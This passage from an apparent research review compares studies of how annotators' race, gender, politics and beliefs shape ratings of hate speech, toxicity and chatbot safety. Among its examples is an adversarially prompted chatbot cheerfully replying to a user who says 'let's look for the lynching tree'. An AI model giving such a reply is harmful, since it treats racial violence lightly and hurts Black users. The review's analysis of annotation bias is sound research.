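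A rater's lean is positive if they are more inclined to see hate in comments about Black people than in comments about white people. Across the whole corpus, the median lean was 0.35 for Black raters and −0.03 for white raters. For a typical Black rater, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers are 1.42 times as high when a comment targets Black people as when an equally hateful comment targets white people. For a typical white rater, the odds are 0.97 times as high, which is almost no difference.

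White raters' median would be close to zero even if they were not even-handed, because Rasch models often set zero at the average rater and about three-quarters of these raters were white. The gap between the groups, 0.38 (an odds ratio of about 1.46), is safer to interpret. Individuals varied far more than the medians suggest, and both groups included people who leaned strongly each way.

Liberals were also more inclined than conservatives to see hate in comments about Black people, as were non-religious raters compared with Christians, women compared with men, and queer raters compared with straight raters. Income and education made no significant difference. The gap in lean was largest for race, but political ideology had a much smaller p-value (about 10⁻¹⁵, compared with about 10⁻⁴ for race), partly because there were far more liberals and conservatives than Black raters. The other characteristics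 are unlikely to explain much of the race gap, because each had a correlation of less than 0.1 with being Black. Putting all of them into one model would have been a stronger check.

(One sentence of the paper describes Black and white raters as "more lenient" towards comments about their own group. All its results show the opposite, so this is probably a slip.)

Sachdeva and colleagues then extended the analysis to eight racial groups, using 55,603 ratings. White, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters all had significantly higher odds of giving a more hateful answer when a comment targeted their own race. The evidence was strongest for white raters (p = 0.0001) and Black raters (p = 0.0007), and weaker for Asian and Middle Eastern raters (p of about 0.02 for each). The results for Native American and Pacific Islander raters were not significant, possibly only because there were too few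 of them. The result for Latino raters was also not significant, but small numbers don't explain it, since there were about as many Latino raters as Asian raters. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest that Latino raters may differ more among themselves.

If white American raters also react more strongly to attacks on their own race, a history of persecution cannot be the only cause of the effect. Loyalty to one's own group, or taking an insult personally, would produce it too.

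### The same corpus with 29 rater groups

*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* covers far more groups from the same corpus, with 29 categories of age, gender, race, religion and sexuality that describe both raters and targets. For each category, it compares in-group raters' answers with everyone else's on posts about that group, using only the question of whether the post contained hate speech.

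The labels differed significantly for 16 of the 29 categories. In-group raters gave more hateful labels in ten of these and less hateful labels in six. Most differences were mild, with a bias intensity between −0.25 and 0.25. At an intensity of 0.25, in-group raters give the more hateful label in five out of every eight disagreements.

Transgender raters were an exception. On posts about transgender people, their labels differed from other raters' in more than 40% of comparisons, and the disagreements were strongly skewed in one direction. But across posts about all kinds of targets, transgender women tended to label posts as more hateful than other raters did, while transgender men tended to label them as less hateful. The group was also very small, with 67 raters left after subtracting the women, men, non-binary raters and "other" from the 7,950 who gave their gender.

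Raters in the oldest age group and Mormon raters also differed considerably from outsiders on posts about their own groups. The Mormon result may depend on only about seven labels, because Mormons were 0.75% of the raters and the corpus has 953 labels for posts about Mormons. This estimate assumes that the researchers assigned posts at random. Pairing each Mormon rater's label with every outsider's label makes the sample look much larger than it is.

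The significance threshold of 0.1 is more lenient than the usual 0.05, but the correction for multiple tests partly offsets this. The bigger problem is that the tests treat labels from the same rater as independent.

All 16 differences are also unadjusted, so some could reflect how strictly a group rates content in general. Older, gay and religious raters judged content more hateful than other people did for most kinds of target. Atheists, lesbians and men tended to judge it less hateful.

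These general tendencies help to explain why the results look more mixed than those of Sachdeva and colleagues, which come from the same corpus. Sachdeva and colleagues adjusted for each rater's strictness, used all ten questions and concentrated on race. A group that sees less hate against itself than outsiders do could still show an own-group effect towards more hate after the adjustment for strictness.

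### Machine-written posts rated by insiders and outsiders

For ModelCitizens, Suvarna and colleagues recruited 828 fluent English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The participants rated posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. The researchers used personal details that Prolific already held to find three in-group and three out-group raters for each post.

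Language models wrote all of these posts. The researchers started with ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements about minorities. They used another model, GPT-4o, to pick out well-formed and informative statements, and kept 2,520, half scored as toxic in ToxiGen and half as harmless. GPT-4o then wrote two imaginary Reddit discussions around each statement, one hostile and one not, and the researchers kept the 4,302 discussions that in-group raters found realistic. The statements and discussions together make up the dataset's 6,822 posts, but these contain only 2,520 different statements, many of which appear three times.

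Invented posts have no real author, so raters could not use what they knew about the speaker or guess from the writing that the speaker belonged to the group. In-group raters therefore had little chance to use any special knowledge of how their community talks, though they could still recognise stereotypes.

The question named the group each post was about. For a post about LGBTQ people, raters scored from 1 to 5 how "toxic, offensive or harmful" they thought it was to the LGBTQ community. Any difference in scores therefore has to come from how harmful raters thought the post was, whereas raters in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus had to notice for themselves whom a comment was about.

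In-group and out-group raters disagreed about whether a post was toxic in 27.5% of cases, which includes an unknown amount of chance disagreement. When they disagreed, out-group raters were more often the ones who called the post toxic. Out-group raters gave higher toxicity ratings than in-group raters to posts about Black people, LGBTQ people and women, and they were also more often the ones who called a disputed post about Jews toxic. For posts about Asians, Asian raters gave the higher ratings and were more often the ones who called a disputed post toxic. In disagreements over posts about Latinos, Mexicans and Muslims, in-group and out-group raters were roughly equally likely to be the ones who called the post toxic.

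Adding a discussion around the statement reduced disagreement for posts about Asian and Black people and increased it for the other six groups. Much of the increase came from missed harm, where outsiders overlooked harm that in-group raters saw in the exchange. Amplified harm was still more common overall. Raters saw the bare statements before the discussions, so practice or tiredness may have contributed to the change.

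Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans have become especially sensitive to prejudice against women, LGBTQ people and Jews, so outsiders overestimate the harm. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the religious make-up of the panels is another possible explanation. They report that Christians made up 97% of the Black in-group raters, 93% of the women, about 63% of the LGBTQ raters, 52% of the Mexican raters, and 43% of the Asian and Latino raters.

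Apart from the Jewish and Muslim panels, which the researchers selected by religion, the three panels with the largest shares of Christians were the only three that gave lower ratings than outsiders. Christians in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus were also less likely than non-religious raters to see hate in comments about Black people. With only six panels, this pattern could easily be a coincidence, and the Jewish panel, which had no Christians, also found fewer posts toxic than outsiders did. The published figures also call for some caution, because the percentages of men and women among the LGBTQ raters add up to 130%. Still, the figures are reason enough to doubt that the women on this panel rated posts as American women in general would.

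The panels may also have been small. One was 96.9% Christian, which matches 31 of 32 raters, and most of the other percentages fit panels of about 30. If so, each in-group rater judged around 80 posts, and a few unusually lenient raters could have lowered a group's average.

### The datasets side by side

| | Specialized Rater Pools | Measuring Hate Speech | ModelCitizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Comments** | 25,500 news comments, about two-thirds of which mention African Americans or LGBTQ people | 39,565 posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube, many of them very hateful | 6,822 posts made from 2,520 machine-written statements |
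| **Raters** | US adults aged 18 to 35 who passed a test on toxicity | 8,472 US crowd workers who passed quality checks | 828 US adults from Prolific who passed attention checks |
| **Ratings per comment** | Five from each of three pools | About 3.5 on average, from any group | Three in-group and three out-group |
| **Question** | Is it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make people leave? | How does it treat the people it targets, and is it hate speech? | How toxic, offensive or harmful is it to the target group? |
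| **Comparison** | Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues: each pool with the control pool, on all comments together | Sachdeva and colleagues: own race with other races, adjusted for strictness. *Human and LLM Biases*: in-group with out-group raters, unadjusted | Suvarna and colleagues: in-group with out-group raters, unadjusted |
| **Result** | LGBTQ raters slightly stricter on toxicity, African American raters about the same as the control pool | Black, white, Asian and Middle Eastern raters see more hate when their own race is the target. Of 29 categories, ten see more hate against their own group than outsiders do and six see less | Black raters, LGBTQ raters and women give lower ratings than outsiders, and Asian raters give higher ones |

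### Why the directions may differ

Asian raters reacted more strongly to attacks on Asians in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, and they gave posts about Asians higher ratings than outsiders did in ModelCitizens. The results for Black raters are less consistent. They were more likely to see hate when the target was Black in one dataset, about as likely as the control pool to call comments toxic in another, and more lenient than outsiders about posts on Black people in a third.

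All of this could be true of the same people, because a raw gap and an own-group effect can have opposite signs. The Black raters in ModelCitizens may have been even more lenient about posts on other groups, but Suvarna and colleagues did not make that comparison.

The wording of the question could also reverse the direction of the difference between groups. A white rater asked how harmful a post is to Black people may choose a high score to be safe, since it seems worse to miss an insult than to be too careful. A Black rater has no such reason to be cautious. If this happened in ModelCitizens, white raters should give lower scores when asked about their own reaction. Testing this requires assigning the two questions to raters at random, which none of these researchers did.

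The datasets also contain different kinds of comments. Many posts in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus are openly hateful, whereas about half of the statements in ModelCitizens were meant to be harmless. Outsiders may overrate harmless remarks that mention a minority and underrate real attacks, which would make them look too strict in a dataset full of harmless remarks and too lenient in one full of attacks. The disputed news comments fit this idea, since the control raters objected to the sympathetic remark about gay relatives and saw nothing wrong with the one about the Black killer. But three hand-picked comments can't test it properly. A proper test would sort the comments by severity without using either group's ratings, because otherwise the sorting would favour one side.

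The toxicity test that all raters in Specialized Rater Pools had to pass would explain small differences between the pools better than reversed ones. Training raters towards the same answers should bring the pools closer together, but there is no obvious reason it would make the more lenient pool the stricter one.

Politics might produce a reversal. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, 54% of raters who answered the ideology question called themselves liberal to some degree and about a quarter called themselves conservative, and liberals more readily saw hate against Black people. If the outsiders that Suvarna and colleagues recruited on Prolific were mostly liberal, and the largely Christian panel of Black raters was less liberal, the outsiders could have given higher scores because of their politics. ModelCitizens doesn't record raters' political views, so it can't be used to check this.

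The researchers also defined outsiders differently. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues excluded African American and LGBTQ people from their control pool. In the other two datasets, a gay white man counts as an outsider when he rates a post about Black people. If members of one minority tend to take attacks on another seriously, including them among the outsiders would raise the outsiders' ratings.

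Specialized Rater Pools would allow the most direct test of an own-group effect, because the same three pools rated comments on every subject and all the individual ratings are public. Anyone could rerun the regressions and add the missing term for each combination of pool and subject.

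## General strictness, past harassment and attacks on one's own side

In-group raters may score a comment higher because they are stricter in general or because it attacks their own group. Surveys can measure general strictness by showing people a random assortment of comments. To isolate the reaction to an attack on one's own group, researchers have changed the target of an insult while keeping its wording the same.

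### Who is stricter about a random comment

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw 20 comments drawn at random from a collection of 107,620, most of them from Twitter and the rest from Reddit and 4chan, an anonymous message board. The researchers chose the collection by Perspective score, favouring the range in which raters had disagreed most in a pilot study, so it left out most harmless comments and was not typical of online talk.

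Participants said how toxic they personally found each comment, on a five-point scale. The researchers did not define "toxic" but asked participants what it meant to them. In the analysis, "moderately toxic" or above counted as toxic. These are some of the odds ratios for a toxic rating:

| Participants | Compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ | Not LGBTQ | 1.64 |
| Had been the target of similar comments | Had not | 1.48 |
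| Had seen similar comments | Had not | 0.78 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 |
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 |
| Parents | Not parents | 1.33 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.24 |
| Women | Men | 0.95 |

These estimates all come from a single regression, so each compares people who were alike in the other characteristics and in education, politics and opinions about technology and toxic content. If non-LGBTQ participants called 20% of comments toxic, otherwise similar LGBTQ participants would call 29% toxic. That gap is far wider than the one in Specialized Rater Pools, probably in part because Kumar's participants applied their own standards, while the raters in Specialized Rater Pools had all passed the same toxicity test.

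(Kumar and colleagues write that gender made no significant difference, but their full regression table gives a p-value of 0.001 for women and 0.003 for non-binary participants. In a survey of this size even a trivial difference can be significant, and the one between women and men is close to trivial.)

The survey cannot show an own-group effect, because the regression does not include which group each comment attacked. An odds ratio of 1.64 could mean that LGBTQ participants were somewhat stricter about all comments, or that they were much stricter about anti-LGBTQ comments and no different on the rest.

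The gap is probably too large for the second explanation to account for all of it. For attacks on LGBTQ people to produce all nine points between 20% and 29%, they would have to make up at least 9% of the collection. At exactly 9%, LGBTQ participants would have to flag every one of them and the other participants none.

The reasons participants ticked for calling a comment toxic also suggest general strictness. LGBTQ participants were more likely than others to tick "threat" (odds ratio 1.87), "insult" (1.39), "profanity" (1.32) and "identity attack" (1.27). Identity attack has the lowest odds ratio of the four, but it should stand out as high if attacks on their own group explained the gap. This is only a hint, since someone could tick "threat" for a threat against gay people.

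People outside targeted minorities can also be strict in general. In the table, people for whom religion is very important have the highest odds ratio. "LGBTQ" may also be too broad a category, since gay and lesbian raters in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus differed from other people in opposite directions.

### Past harassment

In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, 29% of participants said they had been the target of comments like the ones they had just read, and 77% said they had seen such comments before. Those who had been targets were more likely to call a comment toxic, while those who had seen similar comments were less likely. The researchers suggest that targets feel for others who might be hurt, while witnesses compare each comment with worse ones and become desensitised.

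Both explanations are plausible, but the survey is weak evidence for either. The researchers asked about past experience after the rating task, and acknowledge that the ratings may have influenced the answers. Someone who has just called twelve comments toxic may more easily remember receiving such comments.

The lower odds for witnesses could also come from differences in the comments they rated. Participants saw different batches, and the regression did not adjust for how nasty each batch was. Someone who happened to get 20 examples of everyday rudeness would be more likely to have seen such comments before and less likely to call them toxic, which would look like desensitisation even if nobody had become desensitised. Mild batches should also lower the odds ratio for targets, so they would not explain why that ratio was well above 1.

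Past harassment may explain why LGBTQ participants were stricter, since earlier surveys that Kumar and colleagues cite found that LGBTQ people were three times as likely as others to report name-calling, physical threats and sexual harassment. But the regression includes past harassment, so the odds ratio of 1.64 already compares people who gave the same answer about it. Either harassment is only part of the explanation, or a yes-or-no question is too crude to capture it, because someone who was insulted once and someone who endured years of abuse both answer yes.

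The question also didn't cover why someone was targeted. A gay man abused by strangers for his politics gives the same answer as one abused for being gay. The survey therefore can't distinguish people who became stricter about everything after harassment from those who became stricter only about attacks like the ones they suffered.

### Safety ratings of chatbot conversations

When each person rates only 20 comments, a strict rater is hard to distinguish from one who happened to get nastier comments. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, used far fewer people and collected many more ratings from each. They had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations between a person and a chatbot, then removed the careless raters, leaving 104. The people in the conversations had instructions to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe answer.

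Raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A "yes" to any of them gave the reply an overall rating of unsafe. A reply could therefore be rated unsafe for reasons other than hatred, such as endorsing a brand.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, combined these ratings with ratings that people in India and the United States gave to another 990 conversations. This gave them 252 raters and about 101,000 overall ratings, which they analysed with a Bayesian multilevel model. In a multilevel model, every rater and every conversation has its own baseline, like the terms u and v in the regression for deaf and hearing raters. "Bayesian" means that they started with a broad assumption about each effect and updated it with the data to get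 a probability for every possible size of the effect. For example, they put the probability that women and men differ in the estimated direction at 89%, but the probability that the difference is large at only 38%.

Homan and colleagues found clear differences only when they considered race and gender together. South Asian women were more likely than white raters of either sex to give an answer other than "safe". East Asian women were less likely than white raters to call a reply unsafe, with odds about half those of white men. Grouping all Asian women together could hide both differences.

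However, the model includes the rater's race and gender but not whom each conversation was about, so it cannot show an own-group effect. It also has no term for country, so some of the difference between South Asian and white raters may reflect differences between India and the United States.

The model does include one fact about the conversations, how harmful experts considered them. Indigenous raters' estimated chance of calling a reply unsafe rose from 20% for harmless conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while white raters' chance rose by only 11 percentage points. But there were only ten Indigenous raters, and the category covered American Indians, Pacific Islanders and Indigenous Mexicans, among others. Homan and colleagues also report that Indigenous raters without education beyond high school had 3.12 times the odds of giving an unsafe rating, but the plausible range is 0.79 to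 15.71, so the data are compatible with no difference.

(The paper also reports a strong effect of age, but gives its direction as stricter with age in one place and more lenient with age in another.)

One conversation shows what a test of own-group reactions might find. A user said "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when they got back. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of violence against Black Americans explain the gap. That is plausible, but they picked this conversation from 350 to illustrate their point, and with groups this small, chance alone could have produced several gaps this wide across that many conversations.

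A proper test would be fairly easy. The ratings are public, nearly 22% of the 350 conversations concern race, and all 104 people rated every conversation. Someone would only need to mark which conversations concern Black people, then check whether the gap between Black and white raters is wider on those than on the rest. Using the separate answers about unfair bias instead of the overall safety rating would bring the test closer to hate speech.

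### Reddit comments and strict individuals

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, introduced POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 answers from nearly 1,500 people on four tasks. In one task, raters scored 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5 for offensiveness. The comments came from Ruddit, an older dataset, according to *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024). *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) reports that this task had 243 raters, who were representative of US adults in age, gender and ethnicity.

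Pei and Jurgens concluded that raters' backgrounds influenced their answers on all four tasks. But their regression included a baseline for each comment and none for each rater. *Who and What?* reanalyzed the data with a baseline for each rater too, and no overall difference in offensiveness ratings by age, gender, ethnicity, politics, occupation or education remained. The added baseline may explain the change, because without it a few very strict women, each scoring about 50 comments, could make women in general look strict.

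In a subset of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus with 3,556 posts and 1,385 raters, there was also no characteristic of the raters that made a clear difference by itself. This casts some doubt on the general tendencies that earlier work found in that corpus, such as the strictness of older and religious raters, but does not rule them out, because the method deliberately shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero. POPQUORN is also too small to reveal much about minorities, since a representative sample of 243 Americans would include only about 30 Black people.

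In POPQUORN, older raters reacted more strongly than younger ones to the number of hateful words in a comment, although age made no clear difference to ratings overall. This complicates the idea of general strictness, because strictness can depend on the kind of comment without depending on its target.

Differences in general strictness could produce a false own-group effect. Suppose older raters are stricter about hateful words, the deaf raters in a study are older than the hearing raters, and the comments about deaf people contain more hateful words than the other comments do. The gap between deaf and hearing raters will then be wider on comments about deaf people, even if the group under attack doesn't affect anyone's ratings. Subtracting the gap on other comments removes the effect of general strictness only if that effect is about the same for both sets of comments.

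POPQUORN does not record which group each comment attacks, so it cannot show whether, for instance, Black raters react more strongly to attacks on Black people. Researchers could add this information later, as with the chatbot conversations, but most raters judged only a small part of the collection.

### The same insult with a different target

*Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (Enock, Margetts and Bright, 2026) describes five experiments in which the comments about two groups were identical except for the group's name. Each experiment had between 310 and 320 American participants, split about evenly between the two sides of a dispute.

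In the first, Democrats and Republicans read a news item about the coming presidential election and then 48 mock comments. Half were abusive, such as a call to hang all the party's supporters, and half were mildly critical, such as saying the party focused on the wrong issues. Some participants saw all the comments aimed at Democrats, and the others saw them aimed at Republicans. They clicked a flag next to any comment they found offensive and would normally report.

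The next two experiments repeated this with people for and against vaccination, and with people who did and did not believe in human-made climate change. In the last two, the targets were women who supported or opposed abortion rights, and the abuse was misogynistic. In the fifth experiment, unlike the fourth, participants saw attacks on both sides in the same feed.

| Dispute | Abuse of own side flagged | Abuse of other side flagged | Criticism of own side flagged | Criticism of other side flagged |
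|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political party | 50.5% | 43.8% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Vaccination | 55.3% | 49.4% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Climate change | 56.5% | 48.6% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Abortion, one target per person | 65.4% | 53.7% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Abortion, both targets | 60.4% | 56.6% | 4.5% | 2.5% |

Participants flagged more abuse of their own side in all five experiments, but the differences were modest. In the vaccination experiment, the gap was 5.9 points, or between one and two extra flags on 24 abusive comments. Enock and colleagues report that people were 17% to 63% more likely to flag abuse of their own side, but those figures are differences in odds. The percentage of comments flagged was 7% to 22% higher when the abuse targeted their own side.

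General strictness cannot explain these gaps. Opponents of vaccination make up about half of the people in each condition, so if they flag everything more readily, they raise the figures for both targets. Special knowledge is also unlikely to explain the gaps, because the abuse was crude enough for anyone to recognise, and participants also flagged more of the mild criticism when their own side was the target.

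The wording was not perfectly neutral, because two of the 24 abusive comments in the published list for the party experiment contain the word "lefties", which fits Democrats better than Republicans. This flaw is too small to explain a pattern that recurs in the other disputes.

Whether both sides react alike depends on the dispute. In the party experiment, only Republicans treated the two targets differently. They flagged 54.9% of abuse aimed at Republicans and 41.8% of abuse aimed at Democrats, while Democrats flagged 45.6% and 46.1%, respectively. For vaccination, a standard analysis of variance showed no difference between the sides, but a regression better suited to yes-or-no flags did. Enock and colleagues give more weight to the regression, in which supporters of vaccination flagged more criticism of their own side but not significantly more abuse, and opponents flagged more abuse of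 their own side but not clearly more criticism. The climate experiment showed no such difference between the sides.

The party figures also show how misleading a raw gap can be. Democrats flagged 46.1% of the abuse aimed at Democrats, and Republicans flagged 41.8%. This gap arose because Republicans flagged less when the target was Democrats, while Democrats treated both targets almost identically. Someone who had data only on abuse of Democrats could wrongly conclude that Democrats are sensitive to attacks on themselves.

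All the experiments share this ambiguity, because none of them included abuse of an unrelated group, such as supporters of a foreign football team, as a neutral comparison. People may be stricter than usual about attacks on their own side, or more lenient than usual about attacks on opponents they dislike. The distinction matters a good deal for hate speech datasets. Most hearing people have no quarrel with deaf people, so if the effect comes mainly from hostility to opponents, it should be much weaker when they label hate speech against deaf people.

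In the abortion experiments, the gap for abuse shrank from 11.7 points to 3.8 when both targets appeared in the same feed. Enock and colleagues suggest that seeing both sides suffer abuse reminds people that the experience is shared. Participants may also have noticed that they were treating the two sides differently and tried to be fair. The drop comes from comparing two separate experiments, so it is less certain than the differences found within each. But people who rate comments for a dataset usually see attacks on several groups in one sitting, so the smaller figure is probably a better guide to the gap in their ratings.

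Flagging also differs slightly from labelling, because a participant may recognise abuse of an opponent and not care enough to report it. Similarly, 30% of participants in Kumar and colleagues' survey would never remove a comment from an online platform, including some who had rated at least one comment extremely toxic. If participants recognised abuse of opponents but didn't flag it, the experiments exaggerate the difference that would appear in labels.

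### Is the reaction peculiar to minorities?

Climate activists and opponents of vaccination are not protected groups in the usual sense, and neither has a history of persecution comparable to that of Black Americans or Jews. Both still flagged more when their own side was the target, so the reaction is not limited to persecuted minorities. The result for white raters in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus had already suggested this.

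The tendency extends beyond comments. Enock and colleagues describe an older experiment in which Americans watched a video of a protest. Republicans supported police intervention more than Democrats did when the researchers said the protesters were liberals opposing military recruitment, but less than Democrats did when the researchers said they were conservatives opposing an abortion clinic.

A rough comparison suggests that political loyalties may matter at least as much as race. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, the gap in lean between Black and white raters corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.46. That figure combines the reactions of both races, whereas the odds ratios for abuse in the five flagging experiments, from 1.17 to 1.63, are averages of two sides. Squared to make them roughly comparable, they range from 1.4 to 2.7. The tasks and comments were too different for a precise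 ranking, but nothing here suggests that racial minorities are unusually biased in their own favour.

Minority raters may still react for different reasons from partisans. Calling climate activists vermin is ugly, but calling Jews vermin also repeats the language of people who murdered them. The same words can harm one group more than another, and Jewish raters may know this better than others do. An experiment that swapped "Jews" for "climate activists" would change the harm as well as the target, so a higher rating for the attack on Jews would not be evidence of favouritism. Researchers would need to have both groups rate both insults, then check whether Jewish raters see a bigger difference between them than climate activists do. Even then, a bigger difference could reflect either loyalty or a better understanding of what the word has meant.

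Loyalty also cannot explain why Black raters, LGBTQ raters and women in ModelCitizens gave posts about their own groups lower ratings than outsiders did. If those raters were as loyal to their own side as the participants in the flagging experiments, something else outweighed that loyalty.

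## Racist speech: the rater's race and the rater's beliefs

Loyalty to other Black people may lead a Black rater to score an anti-Black comment as more hateful than a white rater would, but the two may also hold different beliefs about racism. Someone of any race who thinks discrimination ended decades ago will probably see little harm in a joke about it. If more white raters than Black raters think so, differences in belief could explain most of the racial gap in ratings.

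### How beliefs can account for a racial gap

Suppose 100 Black and 100 white raters score some comments about Black people from 1 (harmless) to 5 (hateful), and also say whether they think racial discrimination is still common. The invented results are:

| | Average score of those who think it is common | Average score of those who think it is rare | Average score of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Black raters** | 4.1 (80 people) | 3.1 (20 people) | 3.9 |
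| **White raters** | 4.0 (50 people) | 3.0 (50 people) | 3.5 |

The overall gap between Black and white raters is 0.4, but it is only 0.1 between those with the same belief. The other 0.3 arises because 80 of the Black raters but only 50 of the white raters hold the belief associated with higher scores. Statisticians call this mediation. The 0.3 is the indirect effect of race, and the 0.1 is the direct effect.

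Race still matters even if much of its effect on scores is indirect. Black raters may think discrimination is common because landlords have turned them away or shop guards have followed them, so race may be part of the reason for the belief. Replacing the white raters with Black ones would also raise the average score by 0.4. But race would be a poor guide to an individual rater's scores, since a white rater who thinks discrimination is common gives higher scores on average than a Black rater who thinks it is rare.

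The "direct" effect of race includes the influence of any beliefs and experiences that the questionnaire left out, so it does not show that race affects ratings independently of them. The calculation also assumes that the beliefs came before the ratings. If calling several comments racist makes people more inclined to say that discrimination is common, some of the apparent effect of beliefs on ratings is actually an effect of ratings on beliefs.

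### Anti-Black posts

Sap and colleagues measured raters' race and beliefs in two studies. For the first, in spring 2021, they recruited 641 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. About 13% were Black and 85% white, and 59% were liberal and 29% conservative. Everyone rated the same 15 posts. Five were anti-Black, and the others were harmless posts in African American English or posts with swearing. The anti-Black posts contained no slurs or swear words. One demanded a white history month, and another expressed a preference against Black doctors.

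Participants scored each post on how offensive it seemed to them, how offensive it could seem to anyone, and how racist it was. The researchers averaged the two offensiveness scores. Participants then answered questions about their beliefs, mostly by rating their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

To measure racist beliefs, the researchers used five statements from the 1986 Modern Racism Scale, such as that racial minorities are "getting too demanding in their push for equal rights". The scale measures resentment and denial of inequality more than open hatred. Another five statements, including the claim that there is no hate speech, only speech, measured support for the freedom to say offensive things. Three more measured how harmful participants thought hate speech was, for example whether offensive language encourages discrimination against minorities.

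The table gives the correlations between these beliefs and the ratings of the anti-Black posts. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Participants who score higher on | Offensiveness ratings | Racism ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech is harmful | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 |
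| Conservatism | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Empathy | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Race mattered much less. Black participants gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness rating of 3.85 and white participants 3.59, and their racism ratings did not differ significantly. The gap of 0.26 points is about 0.3 standard deviations, which in this sample corresponds to a correlation of only 0.10. Racist beliefs therefore account for about 26% of the variation in offensiveness ratings and race for about 1%. (With equal numbers of Black and white participants, the figure for race would be about 2%.)

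Sap and colleagues did not test whether racist beliefs mediate the link between race and offensiveness ratings, but their published correlations allow a rough estimate. Being Black had a correlation of −0.19 with scores on the racist beliefs scale, and those scores had a correlation of −0.51 with offensiveness ratings. Multiplying the two gives 0.10, which is as large as the whole correlation between race and the ratings. This suggests that the gap between Black and white participants with the same score on the scale would be close to zero. The margin of error is roughly 0.18 points either way, so that gap could still be more than half the original one.

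The same calculation for racism ratings gives 0.11, so beliefs should have produced a racial gap there too, but the researchers found no significant gap. The difference may have narrowly missed statistical significance, or something else may have lowered Black participants' racism ratings and offset the effect of their beliefs.

Conservatives gave much lower ratings than liberals, but politics could not have produced the racial gap in this sample because race and politics were uncorrelated. A characteristic can mediate a racial gap only if it differs between the races. A rater's politics may therefore be a poor substitute for their beliefs about racism.

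The large correlations with racist beliefs also call for some caution. One of the anti-Black posts played down anti-Black racism, and one statement on the belief scale said that discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem. People who agree with that statement are unlikely to call the post racist, because it expresses much the same opinion. To that extent, the correlation shows only that people answered consistently when asked about the same opinion twice. Participants also rated the posts before they answered the questions about their beliefs.

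The second study was closer to ordinary dataset work and used a wider variety of posts, which makes this overlap less of a problem. Sap and colleagues had 173 people rate 571 posts, including 113 that were anti-Black, some of which were also vulgar. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black people rated each post, and the analysis included a baseline for each rater. To save time, they asked participants only one question from each belief scale.

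Raters with more racist beliefs again found the anti-Black posts less offensive and less racist, and those who thought hate speech was harmful found them more racist. Neither the raters' race nor their politics was significantly associated with their ratings. But only about 35 of the raters were Black, so the study could easily have missed a gap as small as the one in the first study.

Support for free speech and racist beliefs are not two separate explanations, since they had a correlation of 0.57 in the first study. Experiments by the psychologists White and Crandall, described in the University of Kansas's *Research shows prejudice, not principle, often underpins 'free-speech defense' of racist language* (2017), suggest a possible reason. Some participants read a news article in which the same remarks were aimed at the police instead of a racial group. Prejudice had no correlation with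 defending those remarks, or with defending rude comments about a coffee shop's customers. Some raters who invoke free speech for a racist post may therefore be defending racist speech in particular rather than speech in general.

Sap and colleagues also compared their raters with the classifier Perspective. Its scores for the anti-Black posts correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored above average on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored below average. They infer that Perspective underestimates anti-Black toxicity in a similar way to people with more racist beliefs. The difference between the correlations narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056), and it may have another explanation. If people with less racist beliefs rated nearly all these posts as very racist, their ratings varied too little to correlate strongly with Perspective's scores.

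### White raters compared with everyone else

*Reconsidering Annotator Disagreement about Racist Language* (Larimore, Kennedy and colleagues, 2021) examined whether the racial gap depends on the subject of a tweet. The researchers had 291 raters label 5,188 tweets and used a statistical model to sort the tweets by topic. White and non-white raters differed significantly on tweets about some racially charged topics. Raters' beliefs could explain this, since a rater's opinion of the police, for example, should affect ratings of comments about policing more than ratings of other comments. The difference could also arise because non-white raters recognised more of the insults on those topics.

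*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed language, criticises this comparison for assuming that all people of colour experience hate in a similar way. The criticism is particularly serious when looking for an own-group effect, because this split counts an Asian rater who judges an insult to Black people as an in-group rater.

The same split reappears in a more recent analysis of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. In *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD*, Ostrowicki and Plisiecki (2026) compared white raters with all others, using 44,813 records of ratings on comments about people of colour. They placed each comment at the average position of its words on a map of meaning, where words with similar meanings lie close together. They then tested whether the parts of the map associated with high hate scores differ by the rater's race.

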